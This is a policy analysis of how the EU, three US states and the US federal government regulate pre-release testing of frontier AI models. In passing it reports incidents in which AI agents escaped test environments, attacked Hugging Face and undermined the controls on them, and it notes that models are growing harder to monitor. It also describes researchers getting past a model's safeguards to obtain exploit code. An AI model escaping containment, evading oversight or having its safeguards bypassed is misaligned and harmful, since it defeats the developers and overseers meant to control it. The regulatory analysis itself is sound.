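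The Code goes further by requiring every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control. But because of the words "and/or", a developer could test whether its model is able to copy itself to another computer or evade monitoring, find that it isn't, and conclude that the risk is low without measuring what the model tends to do. This shortcut would be sensible for a weak model but hard to defend for one like Astra, whose hacking abilities OpenAI itself rates as critical.

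The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods makes this way out harder to use. Apollo Research, AISI and OpenAI all run alignment evaluations before major releases, so a developer that ran none would struggle to claim that its methods were state of the art. This argument is plausible, but neither a court nor the Commission has ruled on it.

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies an alignment test with a fixed method, a minimum number of runs or a pass mark. That may be wise for now, because the results depend so much on the details of the test. But two developers could run very different tests, reach opposite conclusions about similar models and both claim to comply.

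### Why this is not preclearance

A signatory planning to release its first covered model on 1 June, for example, would have to confirm its safety framework at least two weeks earlier, by 18 May, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. The office would then have the framework about a week before release.

The framework describes the company's general method. A separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report, explains the results of the model's evaluations and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office is due to receive this report by the time the model goes on the market. If the company is acting in good faith and submits an interim report on time, it can send the full one up to 15 business days later. In this example, that means around 22 June, when the public could already have been using the model for three weeks.

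The AI Office doesn't have to approve either document before a model goes on sale, so this is not preclearance. The public sees less than the office does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is needed to reduce risks.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, seems to favour a stricter principle. In October 2026 she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Neither the Act nor the Code contains such a rule. A company can rate its model as dangerous, add safeguards, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release it, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Astra.

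### The Commission's powers

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101.

| Provision | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | To assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can include source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
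| Article 93 | Request measures to reduce risk | If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern |
| Article 93 | Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine | After an intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of information or access |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure often quoted in the press applies to AI practices that the Act bans. The Commission considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which gives developers another reason to sign.

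Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but oddly not with Article 55, which contains the evaluation duty. If a developer skipped its model evaluation, the Commission could not use Article 93 to tell it to run the missing tests, but could fine the developer, evaluate the model itself or try to restrict sales.

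The Commission's power to evaluate models is still the strongest part of the scheme, whereas AISI can test only the models that developers choose to share. But the Commission can do little with legal access unless it has skilled testers and secure computers. It was building its own secure test environments in September 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report based on the technology site Heise.

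### Enforcement since August 2026

The incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests came just before the Commission's powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission had planned to rely mainly on informal technical talks with developers and to use its formal powers only if the talks were not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information within the month.

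Accounts differ on the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since Mätzler represents AI developers in dealings with the office and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler says developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

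The Commission did not at first name the recipients of the safety requests. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

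Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The text supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development, which would include a test that goes wrong. But the duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models during testing, the Commission could question OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol but might have no authority over the more capable model in the same attack.

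*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a weak point in the case for Astra.

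In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. By early December, the Commission had announced none of these measures against a model developer. The signatories also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they call for the capacity to check developers' figures on compute and evaluation results. They seem right about this, because the Commission's questions have improved over four months of enforcement but it still relies largely on what the companies tell it.

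### Late standards and the delay for high-risk systems

A second set of testing rules in the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. These are defined by their use, such as selecting job applicants or controlling a safety function in a machine, rather than by the power of the underlying model. Their makers must complete a conformity assessment before sale, and European standards were supposed to specify in detail what to check. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers.

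The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but the work ran on into 2026. According to a European Commission document, most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the rest from 2 August 2027. Companies risked having to prove that they met requirements whose technical details were still unsettled.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. Under its proposal, the duties would have started once standards were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. The final law sets only fixed dates. High-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing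 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These are delays of 16 and 12 months, respectively.

Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, less than five weeks before the first deadline (Council of the EU, 2026). The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

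The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. These duties have no finished European standard either, but the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until one exists. Expert groups wrote the Code in less than a year, much faster than the standards bodies were working. The trade-off is that the Code leaves many technical choices to the companies. A standard precise enough for a conformity assessment would have to settle those choices.

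## California, New York and Illinois: from mandatory tests to disclosure and audit

In 2024, before the EU's testing mandate took effect, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models and barred them from releasing dangerous ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers to describe their tests, but none requires any particular test.

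### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. The bill set no pass mark, so the developer would have decided what risk was unreasonable, and a court would have decided again if the attorney general sued.

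CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists the bill's other main provisions: audits by outside monitors, a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, and clearer legal liability for harm. Under the bill's final text, the auditor would have had to check once a year whether the developer was complying with the bill, but would not have had to test a model.

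Several of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. The objection about size has some merit, as o1-mini shows. But exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so size can't fully explain the veto. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies.

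### What the later drafts lost

Newsom had meanwhile commissioned advice from a group of academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Because companies know most about their own models, the state would trust them to manage the risks but require them to disclose enough for others to check. The recommendations included publishing pre-deployment test results, mandatory incident reports and a legal safe harbour for independent evaluators, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

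State senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. His draft also contained a third-party audit clause, which lawmakers removed before passage. Other late changes, listed in a California Assembly committee analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made risk assessments for internal use confidential, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The final act keeps little of the "verify" half. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model.

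New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Governor Kathy Hochul complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She proposed replacing it with a near copy of SB 53 (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025), and legislators negotiated the return of a few stronger provisions. She signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,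 2026).

The amended act contains neither a ban on release nor the third-party audit that earlier drafts included. Hochul was right that "unreasonable risk" is vague, but the amended act is no more specific about testing. It drops the phrase along with the release decision that the phrase was meant to govern.

Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315. Its legislature passed the bill in May 2026, unanimously in the House, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. SB 1047 had contained a similar audit requirement, so the audit was probably never the main reason that large developers opposed that bill. SB 315 contains no release ban and gives private citizens no new right to sue. OpenAI has called the growing set of matching state laws "reverse federalism", meaning that they could add up to a national standard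 without Congress (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires a yearly compliance audit that has no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) classifies the act as a "testing requirement", but the auditor's job is narrower than that label suggests.

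Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to run 200 hacking tasks on each new model and to add safeguards if the model completes more than ten. The model completes eight, and the developer releases it. The auditor can check that staff ran all 200 tasks, recorded the results honestly and got the right person to sign off. The act doesn't require the auditor to rerun the tasks, find out whether better prompts would have raised the score, or judge whether ten was a sensible limit. If the framework had committed the developer only to "appropriate testing", the auditor would have had less to check.

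The auditor's access rights are also designed for reading documents. The developer must provide all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. An auditor could argue that this includes the model, but the act doesn't mention the model. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. It then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report and sends the same copy to the state. Because the audit is annual and not tied to a release, a model could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor looks at how the company handled it.

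The audit could still make voluntary tests harder to skip. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the auditor must describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. If a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model and then skips the test for one, the auditor should find out, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But expecting this scrutiny also gives companies a reason to promise less.

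To keep auditors independent, the act prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

### The three laws side by side

The table draws on the text of the Illinois act, the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended.

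| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Developers with the heavier duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published by the time of release | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
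| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
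| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

All three laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments.

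Secondary accounts often get such details wrong. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says all frontier developers must set up an internal channel for whistleblowers, but the statute requires this only of large ones. Capitol News Illinois (2026) gives the threshold for catastrophic property damage as $1 million instead of the act's $1 billion.

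The fines for breaking the main duties also apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold and publishes nothing breaks the law but doesn't face these fines. For a company that only just counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

None of the three acts requires developers to run a specific test. The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The framework also explains how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the developer is the first to judge whether letting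 a model use more computation per answer counts as a substantial modification.

The main requirement related to alignment is that a developer's framework must cover the risk that a model will evade oversight while the developer's own staff are using it. A company could meet this requirement with an alignment evaluation, but it could also meet it by describing a monitoring system, without ever measuring what the model tends to do. The EU's Code of Practice leaves a similar gap, but it at least makes outside evaluators the default.

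New York's wording is a little firmer than the others'. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these matters, while California and Illinois require them to describe how they "approach" them. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. That power may matter more than anything in the table, because the office could require developers to report their tests in a common format.

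### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its most visible result is the report that developers must publish with each new model. A system card, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, can meet this requirement. Major developers were already publishing frameworks before the law existed, as the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings. A large developer is now legally required to follow its framework, justify any material change to it within 30 days, and avoid materially misleading statements about it.

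Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. There is therefore no official public count of the incidents companies reported in the year when AI agents broke out of several test environments.

Companies may not have had to report those incidents. CalMatters describes the reporting duty as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise, but the statute also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, and it seems to have done far less than $1 billion in damage. That leaves the deception category, but agents that escape through a software flaw have not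 obviously deceived anyone. The category also excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is designed to elicit an escape.

The RAISE Act as first signed would have handled this case better. It counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident, according to the National Law Review. The amendment replaced that definition with California's.

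California does not appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53 yet. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. He aims to hold the company responsible for the attacks, whereas SB 53 penalizes missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and developers' failures to follow their own frameworks. The suit is therefore weak evidence that the state is enforcing the disclosure rules.

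Two think tanks have assessed the state laws since October. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also defend the approach, but they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. They expect early decisions, such as how much detail frameworks must include, to shape California's policy for years.

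One of the Carnegie writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. This gives them useful expertise, but the report is not quite an outside assessment of the law.

### Whether disclosure should come first

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows how to write a good testing mandate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but people may get hurt if they wait. Disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already recommended SB 53 as a blueprint for this reason.

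The Astra results support part of this argument. AISI measured sharply different rates of unrequested attacks depending on the instructions and other test details. A legislature that had set a pass mark in 2024 would almost certainly have set it for the wrong test. Disclosure also makes a company's promises enforceable, which the Seoul commitments did not do.

Critics object that companies choose both the tests and the thresholds, and that the state has little means of checking what they report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

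Making promises enforceable could also lead developers to write vaguer frameworks over time, which would be poor evidence for later rules. A developer that commits to 500 alignment tests and runs 450 has broken its framework and risks a fine, while a competitor that commits to "testing as appropriate" and runs 20 is probably safe.

The events of 2026 are also a problem for the evidence argument. Newsom changed his position within a year of signing SB 53, but he was responding to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, not to anything the law had revealed. The reports most likely to inform new legislation are confidential, and the first public summary will come out after the state has drawn up its next proposals. A law whose main purpose is to produce evidence should have left no doubt that it covered the year's most important incidents, though it may be unfair to judge a reporting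 system in its first year.

Lawmakers could fix some of this without setting a pass mark. They could require each report to give the number of test runs, the instructions the model received, whether its safeguards were on, and how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Companies would still choose their own tests, but outsiders could compare the results and see when a claim is based on very little evidence.

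### Auditors and the return of the testing mandate

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't be left to assess itself.

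California's new AI laws prepare a supply of qualified auditors, but they don't appear to make frontier developers hire one, so CBS News' headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* overstates them. Newsom's executive order of 18 September supports this reading. It told officials to speed up both laws and to seek expert advice on how state law could *require* frontier companies to host a verification organisation in their labs (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The order also covered a kill switch, outside verification of safety frameworks, and a wider definition of incidents that would include the Hugging Face attack.

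The four experts he convened delivered their recommendations on 18 November. They propose that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design new AI. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical incidents.

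In some respects this goes further than the bill Newsom vetoed. Testing would begin during training as well as before release, so it would also cover the period in which the July incidents happened.

The experts also address a weakness in the Illinois audit. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. If the state assigned auditors, a company couldn't replace a strict one with a lenient one. Saurous's admission is more credible because METR itself depends on access from the labs.

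Deciding what the tests should measure and what result should count as failure is harder. The experts want state standards to refer to national and international ones, but hardly any exist for alignment. California would have to write its own or let the licensed auditors choose, with the same risk of conflicting results as in the EU.

Lawmakers can introduce bills starting 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide on any new mandate, unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

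## The US federal government: voluntary review under unpublished rules

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release. Since June 2026, the US government has invited them to submit their most capable models for a security review under Executive Order 14409. That month, the government also forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Officials finished the detailed rules for the review in August but kept them secret, so outsiders have to judge the scheme from the order and a few cases.

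### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and required them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

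Measuring ability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a small but capable model like o1-mini could still qualify. But while a developer can estimate its training compute before a training run, it can't predict its model's score on a secret test and can only ask the government whether the model qualifies.

The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for access. A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. The government also helps choose the trusted partners.

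Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before a broader release (for example, Fortune, 2026). The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else, so a public launch could come months after the government first gets access without anyone exceeding the 30 days.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the administration could not lawfully have created one without some authority from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the clause rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration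 approves medicines, even though the benchmark provides the foundation such an agency would need. The benchmark does provide that foundation for hacking, but an approval agency would need other tests for biological weapons or deception.

Under one clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer can't rely on the order to challenge the NSA's decision in court.

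### What CAISI tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main point of contact for testing commercial models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

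The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access is much better than what the Illinois audit law guarantees.

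The public learns little from these evaluations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for transparency about the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

CAISI focuses on capabilities and risks that affect national security and also tests safeguards. Neither NIST's announcement nor the executive order mentions an alignment evaluation. The secret framework could include one, but the order called only for a benchmark of cyber capability. Such a benchmark could show that a model can carry out a supply-chain attack, but not how often it does so without being asked, which is what AISI measured in Astra.

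Two other federal documents come closer to addressing alignment. One, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. It does not govern what companies release.

The other is a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, which CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued in October. They deal with AI agents that act without instruction and undermine the controls on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. This is sensible advice after the July incidents,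 but it doesn't ask anyone to measure how often a model misbehaves. (CAISI now goes by CAISSI, after Trump told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

### The export-control directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence, had fewer. The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

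Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a directive under export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the government's concern.

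The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from the company whose product was at stake, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

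If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government reacted to a bypass without establishing that it gave attackers anything new. Anthropic argues that companies and governments have no agreed way to judge this. It has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could already do the same.

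Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after they took effect on 12 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, so the public was without it for 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the length of the episode down to two weeks in its headline.

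Government testing before release did not protect Anthropic afterwards. Officials could reasonably argue that the Amazon report was new evidence and that no test should bind them forever. But Anthropic didn't know what standard it had failed or what would count as fixing the problem. The company said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. It also claimed that applying the June standard to all developers would halt nearly all new frontier releases. That is plausible if, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

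### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

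OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to a report cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said in its announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

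All of this happened before the voluntary framework existed, since the agencies had until 1 August to write it. OpenAI described its co-operation as voluntary, and no known order required it. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best models offline, so it had good reason to expect serious consequences if it refused.

The case also shows that a review focused on misuse can miss what a model's agents might do unprompted. Officials had asked for the limited release so that they could find threats before hostile users got access. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, the same month the administration cleared the model. The attack came from an internal test, so the clearance didn't cause it.

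### The August framework and the review of Astra

The administration met its deadline. In early August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet to discuss it on 4 August, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

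In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it but that developers of open models had largely been left out. The omission is serious because open models are harder to fit into the scheme. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so the developer can't limit the release to selected customers or recall the model for 19 days.

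The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The administration does not appear to have released it as of early December.

GPT-6 Astra should have been the first major case under the finished framework. OpenAI rates its hacking abilities as critical, so almost any cyber benchmark would probably cover it. The company started rolling it out on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to start by about 4 August, the day of the industry meeting. There seems to be no detailed public account of the review, so outsiders don't know whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long officials had it, or whether they asked for any changes.

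It is also unclear what the government would have done if it had objected. Under the order, OpenAI could have gone ahead anyway, but the June directive suggests that officials might then have turned to export controls.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order does not create a licensing requirement, because nothing in it makes government approval a legal condition of releasing a model. Critics argue that the government still controls releases in practice.

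*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued on 26 June that the order had in effect established mandatory preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion. It says the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them, with no explicit authority from Congress. Because the criteria are secret, an administration could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's for political or financial reasons. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October piece on the framework, so those two pieces are not independent assessments.

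Conner has grounds for suspicion, because the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's work for the Defense Department. But he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Fable 5 case also does not fully support his claim that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic had co-operated with government testers, and nothing in its account suggests that it had refused a request about the model.

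Conner overstates the conflict in calling the June directive a stark contradiction of section 3(c). The clause provides only that nothing in *that section* authorises licensing, and the directive relied on separate national security powers. The restriction under those powers applied to access by foreigners, so a company able to verify nationality could in principle have kept serving Americans. But almost no consumer service can do that at short notice, so in practice the directive worked as a recall.

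The main argument for the scheme is national security. A staggered release is meant to give US intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals or hostile governments can use a model. De Mooy, who is otherwise critical of the scheme, accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

Speed is another advantage. Officials acted on Fable 5 within three days of its launch, whereas New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. A voluntary scheme can also change as fast as the models do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the order on the day it was signed for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations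 could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies.

Security justifies some of the secrecy. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them, making the scores much less informative. But De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the strength of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, its maximum length and its possible outcomes without revealing any tests.

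De Mooy also proposes that a developer should be free to release its model if the time for review runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She would add written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. These changes would make the scheme more formal but weaker than preclearance.

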